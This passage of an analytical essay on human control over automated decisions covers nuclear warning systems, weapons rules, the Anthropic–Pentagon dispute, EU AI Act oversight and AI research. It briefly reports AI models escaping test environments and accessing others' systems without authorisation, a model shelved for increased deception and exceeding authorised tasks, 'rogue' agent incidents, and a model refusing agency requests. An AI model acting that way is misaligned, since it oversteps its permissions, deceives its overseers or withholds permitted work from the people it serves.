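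### Can a well-run organisation make up for a dangerous system?

Perrow thought that dangerous systems needed both centralised and decentralised decisions, and he doubted that one organisation could provide both. Tight coupling requires fast decisions from the top, where people can see the whole system, while complexity requires decisions by the operators on the spot, who are the only ones likely to understand a strange combination of small failures.

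In 1984 three researchers at Berkeley, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began to study organisations that appeared to run dangerous operations safely, including air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. They founded what became known as the high-reliability school. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) found that about half of a carrier's officers left every year and nearly the whole crew changed about every 40 months. Yet crews kept flying jets safely from a small, crowded deck.

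The researchers attributed this partly to the constant turnover, because almost everyone on board was always teaching or learning, and newcomers kept questioning old procedures. Long-serving petty officers preserved the knowledge. The navy's steep hierarchy also relaxed during flying. Any sailor on deck who saw a danger, even the lowest-ranking, had a duty to stop flight operations without asking a superior, and would not be punished for being wrong. The one carrier that had to shorten its preparations by two weeks finished training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw the risks rise.

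Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that 776 naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. But the navy also introduced angled decks, better landing aids and more reliable engines over those decades, so the figures can't show how much of the fall came from the way the navy was organised.

Leveson and colleagues criticize the sailor example more sharply because the sailor could only stop flying, which almost always led to a safe state, as carriers usually operate far from other traffic. A pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may meet another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and they cite recent near misses of this kind. The power to stop something is easy to give to a junior person, as it was to a machine on the railways, because in both cases stopping requires little knowledge of the rest of the system.

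They also object that the school picked organisations with good safety records and credited the habits it saw there, though organisations with poor records might have the same habits. The researchers had also watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather without losing a battle. Roberts acknowledges in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the early studies looked at particular units, which did not necessarily represent the whole organisation. The same navy operated the carriers and *Vincennes*. Rochlin himself called the loss of Flight 655 a "failure of control" in a 1991 study, cited in Clarke's *Drs. Pangloss and strangelove meet organizational theory* (1993).

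Scott Sagan, the political scientist who thinks luck played a large part in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. He regarded this as a difficult test for Perrow because the country's leaders gave safety a high priority, the crews were highly disciplined, and there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan, quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019), writes that the optimists believed good organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties", even though people are not perfectly rational. They expected to find backup channels, decisions made close to the danger, continuous training and learning from near misses.

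Sagan, however, searched formerly secret archives and found a history of close calls behind the good record. He concluded in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that Perrow's theory explained them better. He was even more pessimistic than Perrow in some respects, because military units had reasons to protect their own interests and strict discipline could discourage people from reporting mistakes. He also argued that safety devices can cause accidents. The alarms of June 1980, for example, began with messages that NORAD sent only to check that its lines were working.

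Close calls are hard to use as evidence because each one is both a failure and a recovery. The test data that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979 fit Perrow's theory, but the direct sensor links that exposed the mistake within a minute are what the optimists recommend. Leveson and colleagues think both schools overemphasize backup equipment, which protects well against random breakdowns but poorly against design errors that can make the original and the backup fail together. The National Research Council gave similar advice about air traffic control in 1998, recommending that recovery from a failure never depend on skills that are likely to fade.

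The comparison between Aegis and Patriot is more useful than either theory for understanding who gets control. Both systems belonged to the same country, faced similar threats and could fire by themselves. The navy invested more in training and let its captains write the rules. Its crews supervised the machine better than the Patriot crews did, although *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* show that they could still fail badly. Good organisation explains much of the difference in how well people used their control, but not why they had it.

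### Professions that can object

A profession able to object is neither necessary nor sufficient for human control. The Interstate Commerce Commission ordered automatic train stops in the 1920s even though train drivers in the United States disliked them. Airline pilots have strong unions but still fly with TCAS. Air traffic controllers were at their weakest when the FAA tried to automate their work with AERA. Missile crews have no union, yet people kept the decision to launch.

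Unions have had more influence over how automation is introduced. Paris moved its metro drivers to other work when it automated their lines. In the 1990s, after several public failures of new FAA technology, the Clinton administration gave American controllers a legal right to take part in designing and introducing new equipment. Vaughan describes how they used this right in 2004, when controllers from Boston and Manchester, New Hampshire, moved into a shared radar room with new automated equipment.

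The new room was bright and high-ceilinged, and its workstations were so wide that controllers could no longer hear their neighbours. Supervisors sat inside a ring of desks with only three exits, so they could not reach controllers quickly. Manchester staff were also supposed to learn Boston's harder airspace, but the first two trainees failed. A group of managers, union representatives and controllers then split the ring into two smaller ones with four exits each, redivided the airspace, and let Manchester controllers choose whether to train for the harder work. The FAA later treated Boston as a model for other mergers.

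The controllers, who did not refuse the equipment, found problems that its designers had missed, and they had the power to get them fixed. The FAA gave up this benefit of an organised profession when it introduced SMART in 2026 without involving the controllers' union.

### Public investigation of failures

Investigations changed more of these arrangements than any other feature in the table, but often by giving the machine more authority. The Cerritos collision led Congress to require TCAS, and the Überlingen investigation strengthened the case for having pilots follow TCAS when it conflicts with the controller. The 2008 train crash in California led to brakes that a driver cannot override by acknowledging a warning. After the Fort Totten collision, by contrast, Washington's trains returned to manual driving for about 15 years.

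Public investigation therefore does not explain refusal well. It seems instead to move authority to whichever side performed better, provided somebody acts on the findings. Japanese investigators were already looking into the contradictory orders of 2001 when the aircraft collided over Überlingen. NASA's record is worse. In 2003, 17 years after *Challenger*, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up during re-entry, and investigators concluded that NASA had never fixed the causes of the earlier disaster.

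Perrow warns that accident investigators often have an interest in blaming the operators, because retraining people is cheaper than redesigning a plant. He adds that they tend to look only at places where something went wrong. If they find conditions A and B at an accident site, they blame A and B without checking how many plants had both and ran safely.

### Too immature or too expensive

The simplest explanation, which requires no theory about institutions, is that people may have kept these jobs because the machines did not work or cost too much. This best explains the case of AERA, which was abandoned along with its computers. It also explains much of the delay in train control and part of why main lines still have drivers. Air traffic control does not prove that society chose human judgment, because the software was years late.

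Technical limits do not fully explain why people remain in control. Aegis is the clearest example, because captains leave off an automatic mode that the navy has already paid for. In 1968, planners at Strategic Air Command called "fire on warning" the best military answer but politically unacceptable, so their objection was political rather than technical. The Soviet Union is another example if Hoffman is right that its planners considered a fully automatic system and chose a crew instead.

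Immaturity may also be a result of resistance. Korzekwa notes that until about 1970, every doubling of the world's nuclear power capacity cut the cost of new plants by a roughly constant fraction. After that, opposition and regulation reduced the number of plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn. To see how much this can matter, suppose each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent. Three doublings would then bring the cost down to about half:

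0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

If nobody is allowed to build a technology, it stays at its original price, and opponents can then say it is too expensive. The Interstate Commerce Commission suspected something similar in 1922, when it blamed the railways for doing so little to develop the devices they called unready.

### Technologies that people resisted

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has collected cases of resisted temptation, which it defines as situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about harm that would not directly affect them. The researchers find possible cases by brainstorming, asking other people and reading widely. They then choose a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it, including how much value was lost and what caused the resistance.

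By October 2023 they had investigated three. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives these estimates:

| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main source of resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups who oppose experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition that grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
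| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards that take the blame for harm but not for delay |

The same page lists about a dozen other possibilities that nobody on the project had investigated, from airships to the genetic engineering of humans.

Geoengineering, here meaning spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, shows how a small group can stop something early. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) describes an informal taboo that kept the subject to one or two scientific papers a year until Paul Crutzen, a prominent scientist and journal editor, broke it in 2006. By 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. Researchers had attempted two outdoor experiments since 2010, but neither had gone ahead by March 2023. Opponents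 block these experiments, and governments will not use the method until experiments show that it is safe.

The huge sums overstate the incentive for any one actor. AI Impacts estimates that a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year from geoengineering, 1 percent or less of the global benefit. Korzekwa says the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance is uncertainty about who could collect the gains. AERA had the same problem on a smaller scale, because the FAA would have paid for the computers while airlines saved the fuel.

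Few of the cases in the comparison table would meet AI Impacts' definition. A mistaken nuclear launch would probably destroy the country that ordered it, so a president who holds back is also protecting their own country. An Aegis captain who keeps automatic fire off to protect airliners comes much closer to meeting the definition. The project also looks at whether people use a technology at all, whereas all of these fields use machines heavily and differ in which decisions they leave to them.

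The table leaves out social norms, which Korzekwa thinks can strongly restrain a technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. The Aegis officers Montgomery interviewed believed that a person should always make the decision to use lethal force, and the nuclear planners of 1968 expected political objections for similar reasons. Such beliefs may have done as much as any institution to keep the key at red. Their effect is hard to measure separately, because people tend to hold them most firmly about the decisions with the worst consequences.

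### Eight cases are not enough

The table has eight features. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 256 combinations:

2⁸ = 256

Eight cases can cover at most eight combinations of features, so several explanations will always fit equally well. Some features also occur together. Airliners have licensed crews, strong unions and independent investigators, while the military cases have neither strong unions nor independent investigators. If aviation handles automation better than the army does, the table cannot show which of these features explains the difference.

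The selection of cases is also biased, because historians are drawn to famous cases of human control rather than to the thousands of machines that took over without a dispute. The table includes some adoptions to correct for this, but they are also well known. AI Impacts has the same problem because it looks for technologies that people resisted. Its cases can show that resistance is possible and how it works, but not how often it succeeds.

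The nuclear record is the weakest evidence of all. About 47 years have passed since the launch-under-attack option entered the war plan, and nobody has launched by mistake. If the chance of a mistaken launch had been 1 percent every year, the probability of such a clean record would still be

0.99⁴⁷ ≈ 62 percent

At 6 percent a year it would be about 5 percent. The record is therefore reasonable evidence against a very high risk, but it isn't enough to tell whether a system fails once in a century or once in 10,000 years. In *On the Brink*, Sagan complains that American nuclear policy too often seems to assume that accidents will not happen. He adds that no sensible goal requires keeping more than a thousand weapons ready to fire at short notice.

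### Which explanations survive

Two explanations fit the cases in the table reasonably well. The first is how much time a person has to act, combined with whether a wrong action or a late one does more harm. Where a person has less than about a minute and a late action does more harm, officials give the machine authority, as with TCAS. Where both errors would be disastrous, officials look for ways to avoid a hurried decision. Submarines reduce the pressure on presidents to decide quickly, and rules written before a battle do the same, less completely, for captains. The second explanation is the immaturity and cost of the technology, which accounts for most of the civil cases in which people had enough time and kept the job.

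Irreversible harm does not explain the outcomes on its own, but it is part of the first explanation. Personal responsibility, organised professions and public investigation do not explain who got control, although each can improve how people use it. Whether a rival exists does not explain the outcomes in general, but it may still decide some cases, as it did for LIFFE's traders.

Patriot does not fit this pattern well. The army gave the system authority to fire because there was so little time to decide, but in 2003 the sky was full of friendly aircraft, and firing by mistake was a much greater risk than waiting too long. Commanders restricted the system only after it had contributed to the deaths of two British airmen. Officials may therefore decide how much authority to give a machine based on the war they expect, and correct that decision after fatal accidents.

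Maastricht could provide a good test of whether immature technology and cost explain why people are still in charge. If its engineers produce software that separates simple flights safely and cheaply, and regulators or controllers still refuse to use it, then something else is keeping them there. If the centre adopts the software without much argument, AERA was probably just too early.

Airport control towers are a promising place to isolate the effect of rivalry, because competition varies between them while most other things stay the same. British airports can put their tower services out to tender, while the FAA itself runs most of the busy towers in the United States. Controllers in both countries have similar training, face similar dangers and have similar time to act, and both countries have controllers' unions and independent investigators. If operators that compete for tower contracts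 hand decisions to machines much sooner than operators that don't, rivalry matters more than these eight cases suggest.

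## Laws and pledges that reserve decisions to people when AI is used

In most of the earlier cases, accidents, budgets and military habit determined which decisions people kept, often long after the machines were introduced. With AI, some governments have tried to settle this in advance by promising to reserve certain decisions for people. These promises bind different parties, and an outsider would often be unable to tell whether someone had broken one.

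### The nuclear pledges

In July 2022, before a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep people in control of, and involved in, every action critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting in Peru, affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, Congress put a related principle into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025.

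| Text | Whom it addresses | What people must keep | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pledge, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision | Political promise |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | US government | Positive human actions in carrying out the president's decision | Statute, but only a statement of policy |
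| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Nuclear-armed states | Control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI | Recommendation |

Because the 2022 pledge includes the word "informing", a government that let software alone judge whether missiles were coming would arguably break it, but would keep to the 2024 statement as long as a person gave the order. The American act mainly protects the later steps, in which crews check that an order is authentic and carry it out.

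No outsider can reliably check any of these promises. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but not to tell how far an officer relied on a program's assessment. An inspector who examined the software would not know what the next update would change. Governments could more easily show each other physical steps, such as a key that a person must turn. Congress can question American officials in closed hearings, but the act sets no penalty for ignoring its policy.

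*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes China's agreement in 2024 as a valuable first step. Russia joined neither the 2022 pledge nor the 2024 statement. A Russian promise would matter especially because of Perimeter, the Soviet-built system that automates part of the order to retaliate.

About 115 states supported the UN resolution in late 2025, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. The United States had already made a broader promise of its own, so it was probably objecting to the UN's terms rather than to human control itself. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons made a similar appeal, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

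### Control of the warning

Critics now focus on what happens before the launch decision. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. A president may keep the sole power to launch while AI selects the information that reaches the command post, ranks the responses and speeds up the fighting that led to the crisis. Kimball fears that commanders under pressure will choose from options that leave out creative ways to avoid escalation. He adds that the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions or held sustained talks on how to apply the principle.

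Even before AI, presidents depended on summaries they could not check and on options that planners had written years earlier. AI could make this dependence more dangerous by producing a fluent explanation for a mistaken warning, whereas the faulty chip of June 1980 produced numbers that officers found strange.

There is also a reasonable case for using AI in early warning. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, argued in 2024 that AI could improve leaders' decisions as long as it never made the decisions itself. Software can compare many sensors, detect readings that don't fit the physics of a missile, and search for signs of a cyberattack. In June 1980, a program that compared NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data could have flagged the contradiction within seconds.

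AI could also give people more time. If software had saved two of the roughly eight minutes that remained after radar confirmation in the 1970s, a president could have used them to ask questions. The benefit disappears if officials use the saved time to prepare more strike options or shorten the conference.

Engineers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train a system on, so they would have to rely heavily on simulations. The false alarm of November 1979 was a simulation that reached the live screens. A program trained to recognise simulated attacks might have been very confident that the attack was real.

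Merging the sensors could also remove the independence that makes a second one useful. In the earlier example, satellite and radar shared one false alarm in 1,000, and a third of confirmed warnings were real. If the merging software caused the two sensors to share one in 100, only about 5 percent of confirmed warnings would be real.

These problems are a reason to use AI to raise doubts about a warning but not to confirm one. Software that wrongly raised doubts about a real attack would still delay the response, but submarines would make that delay less dangerous.

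It is unclear how urgent the problem is. Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to integrate AI into nuclear command systems. Scharre and Depp think nuclear uses are a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work continues on protecting nuclear communications from cyberattack. Their account is more specific about the United States, but it is little reassurance about a future crisis, because analysts may bring the tools and habits of conventional war into a nuclear one.

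Kimball proposes a binding agreement on human control, technical talks on automatic barriers that would block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation, and an end to plans for prompt retaliation. Of the three, ending those plans would add the most time for people to decide, but military planners have resisted it the longest.

### Directive 3000.09

For other weapons, the main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

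The word "appropriate" gives the department wide discretion. American officials have said that the right level depends on the weapon, the setting and the mission, and that human judgement need not mean manual control. An Aegis captain who approves a doctrine statement months before an attack has exercised judgement over the shots that follow, even if nobody approves each one. The wording therefore permits human-in-the-loop systems, human-on-the-loop systems and some with no supervisor during the attack.

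Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the forces receive them. At both stages, the reviewers include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They consider whether the weapon will work as intended against an adversary who adapts, whether operators can understand and deactivate it, and whether it will stay within the commander's limits on time and area. Lawyers also review it. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal one.

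The directive exempts supervised weapons from senior review if they defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and if they target objects and not people. This covers the uses for which Aegis and Patriot have automatic modes. The 2023 version extended the exemption to the supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. That is close to the case Captain Galluch found hard to judge, an Aegis ship in automatic mode with nobody on board.

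The exemption makes sense when responding too late would mean losing the ship. But Patriot, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, was a supervised defensive system of this kind. The directive still requires testing, training and clear controls for exempt weapons, but it sets no minimum time for the supervisor to intervene and no maximum rate of false targets.

Outsiders can check very little because the reviews are internal and often secret. Congress now gets somewhat more information, because the defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires periodic reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to report waivers. But the directive is the department's own policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

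International law may eventually set firmer rules. UN talks in November 2026 ended with a commitment to develop regulations for autonomous weapons by 2028, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the agreement, and according to CNA's version of the report, it left open whether future rules would be legally binding.

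### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In early 2026 Anthropic, which supplies the Claude AI models, tried to keep a stricter limit than the directive sets. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's contracts for military use banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the dispute developed.

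In autumn 2025 the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, threatening to name the company a supply chain risk or force it to provide Claude under the Defense Production Act, a law for supplies essential to national security.

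Anthropic refused, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. The company's objection to surveillance also rested on rights. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth mainly objected to a company having a veto over military operations. He told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other suppliers had never raised them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If so, the arrangement would have been useless for decisions that must be made in seconds, such as when a ship's crew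 has to stop a missile.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the department's position, makes a broader argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He thinks a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty, because commanders need to know that an essential tool will be available.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about their draft contract that "we are very close here".

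### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company a fair procedure and misused a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She also set aside the wider bans. The department could still choose another supplier, but it could not impose these penalties.

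According to her ruling, Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model that the department had installed. Its ban on autonomous warfare was purely contractual. Anthropic could not detect violations itself, so compliance depended on the department's honesty and on insiders who might report a violation.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department on the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal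 appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The rulings can coexist because the laws define a supply chain risk differently. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, explains that the majority read the 2018 procurement law broadly enough to cover changes made without bad motive. Anthropic could not alter an installed model, but it would train the next one, and the department could not keep using old versions forever.

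The possibility that an AI model will refuse a task because of its training is a better argument than the fear of a remote shutdown. A commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 for this reason. The department can reduce the danger by testing each new version before installing it, but tests won't reveal every refusal. The same argument applies to any supplier that trains its models to decline some requests, so it does not by itself show why Anthropic was a greater risk than its competitors.

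On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the appeals court's ruling keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain, and Lin's ruling against the other designation and the wider bans also stands.

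The dispute was about whether a supplier may limit how its product is used, and neither court decided whether a machine should be allowed to choose and attack targets. A contract can restrict a use that the law permits, and Anthropic's clause was stricter than Directive 3000.09. But the clause binds only one company's product, and the department can buy from a rival that accepts every lawful use. A rule that applied to all suppliers would remove the competitive disadvantage of setting such limits, as the American rules on collision-avoidance equipment did for airlines.

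### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets a human oversight rule that applies across suppliers, though not to weapons. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

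The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves strangely and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output. The article requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. It also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check helps much less if both people see only the same score. If each independently misses one wrong match in ten, both will miss one in 100, but if the same misleading score leads both to make the same mistakes, they will miss one in ten.

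Knowing about automation bias does little to protect people from it. The students in Skitka's flight study knew their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Providers could protect people better by showing them evidence from outside the AI system, or by asking for their own judgement before revealing the system's.

The workload matters just as much. Suppose an overseer has six working hours to check 1,000 recommendations:

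6 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000 = 21.6 seconds each

If a proper check takes two minutes, an overseer can check only 180 of 1,000 decisions in six hours. The overseer may have the power to reject all 1,000, but more than 800 will pass with little or no scrutiny. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time per decision, although an authority could argue that oversight at this pace is not effective.

Article 14 has stronger enforcement than the military pledges. Providers must document how oversight works, national authorities can demand that documentation, and fines for breaking the rule can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies. But many providers are allowed to assess their own systems before selling them. To find out whether oversight works, an authority would need to mix known errors into real cases and count how many the overseers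 catch. Article 14 does not specifically require such a test.

These duties are also not yet in force. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it that year. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

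Even then, Article 14 will directly govern few of the fast decisions in the earlier cases. The act excludes military systems and doesn't list share trading as high-risk. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to aviation or main-line railways, but European officials must take its requirements into account when they write the rules for those industries. They will have to adapt it carefully, because a stop button cannot put an aircraft in flight into a safe state.

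## Whether the same features exist in AI development and use

In the earlier cases, machines mostly took over where people would have acted too late, and people kept many slower decisions because the machines were immature or expensive. Both conditions apply to AI in late 2026, but in different kinds of work.

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks using accounts and tools that people give them. Some shop, send email or write software for a user, and others defend computer networks. AI companies also use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process in which each generation of models helps build a better one.

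### How much time a person has

Network defence can leave a person too little time. Suppose every infected computer infects one more each minute, and a security analyst needs five minutes to confirm the first alarm. By then the attacker has 32 computers:

2⁵ = 32

An agent that disconnected the first computer within a second would stop the attack, and if the alarm were false, one employee would lose perhaps an hour's work. The case for automatic action is about as good as it is for train brakes. It is much weaker if the agent can also disconnect a hospital's patient records, because a mistake could delay treatment. Security software can do great damage by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

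An agent that books travel rarely faces such a deadline, so it can wait for approval. But a user who has to approve 200 steps a day may soon stop reading them, much as Citigroup's trader overrode hundreds of warnings without scrolling down.

AI research is slower still. Training a large model takes months, and new chips and data centres take years, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. It applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a job gains when only part of it speeds up. If AI does 80 percent of the research ten times faster and the other 20 percent takes as long as before, the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster:

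1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.6

Even then, a company would usually have days or weeks to decide whether to train a model, use it internally or release it, so lack of time would not force it to give those decisions to a machine.

### Why people still steer most AI research

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company had not seen its overall progress accelerate significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). According to Huxiu, the company counted a change as fully autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction, and 11.9 percent met that standard.

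The figure measures how much help the AI needed, not how well people checked its work. An engineer who sends four instructions to get a program running has directed the AI but may never have read the code. At 11.9 percent, a laboratory that made 10,000 changes a month would make 1,190 of them with hardly any human involvement.

People probably still do this work because the models cannot yet do it alone. If so, the human share could shrink without anyone formally deciding to reduce it. Congress had to pay for new computers before AERA could take over from controllers, whereas a laboratory gives up a little control each time an engineer accepts a change from a model after giving it less instruction than the time before.

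DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His claim is compatible with the October figures, because the term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. But a company that thinks self-improvement lets it release models faster has a reason to want less human involvement.

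In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing unintended aims was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but again mainly because the models were not capable enough. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and it was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If that is correct, then as its models become more capable, Anthropic will rely more on safeguards that METR considers unproven.

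### What stopping costs

Some agent tasks have a safe state. A user can stop an agent that is comparing hotel prices without causing harm. But if someone stops an agent that is moving customer records when it has deleted the old copies and not yet written the new ones, the records are lost. Designers can prevent this by making the agent keep the old copies until it has written the new ones, but they cannot design a stop button that recalls a sent email or reverses a completed payment.

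AI research appears easier to stop, because a company can pause training and resume from a saved copy, or withhold a finished model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, shortly before its planned October release. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

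OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the decision seems to have delayed it by a few weeks. This is good evidence that a company with strong rivals can stop a release. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do if it had no replacement nearly ready and expected to lose its customers.

An unreleased model can also cause harm. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents during testing. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, 2026). Withholding a model is a safe state only if the company can keep it inside the test environment.

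### Who answers for the decision

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and, with six company leaders, a separate accord. The order tells federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also presents the order as a change of term.

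The accord has more to do with control. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, agreed to four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that tests those controls
- an independent external auditor
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

In December the companies each agreed to form an internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The board committees will also aim to meet by the January date. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

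None of the four layers makes one person answerable for a model or for what an agent does. If an agent harms someone, the company that trained it, the business that set it up and the user who gave it a password can blame one another. The user is the easiest to blame, even if he or she approved a hundred-step plan that no user could realistically check. Legislators could require the heads of AI companies to certify their controls every year, as the heads of American brokers must, but this would add little safety if executives signed without understanding the model.

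### Rivals that gain from speed

AI companies have more to gain from speed than most operators in the earlier cases. Trump has described AI as a race with China that has a winner, a loser and no "second place". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Stafford and colleagues, models technology races and finds that those between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. In their model, spending on safety can increase the risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

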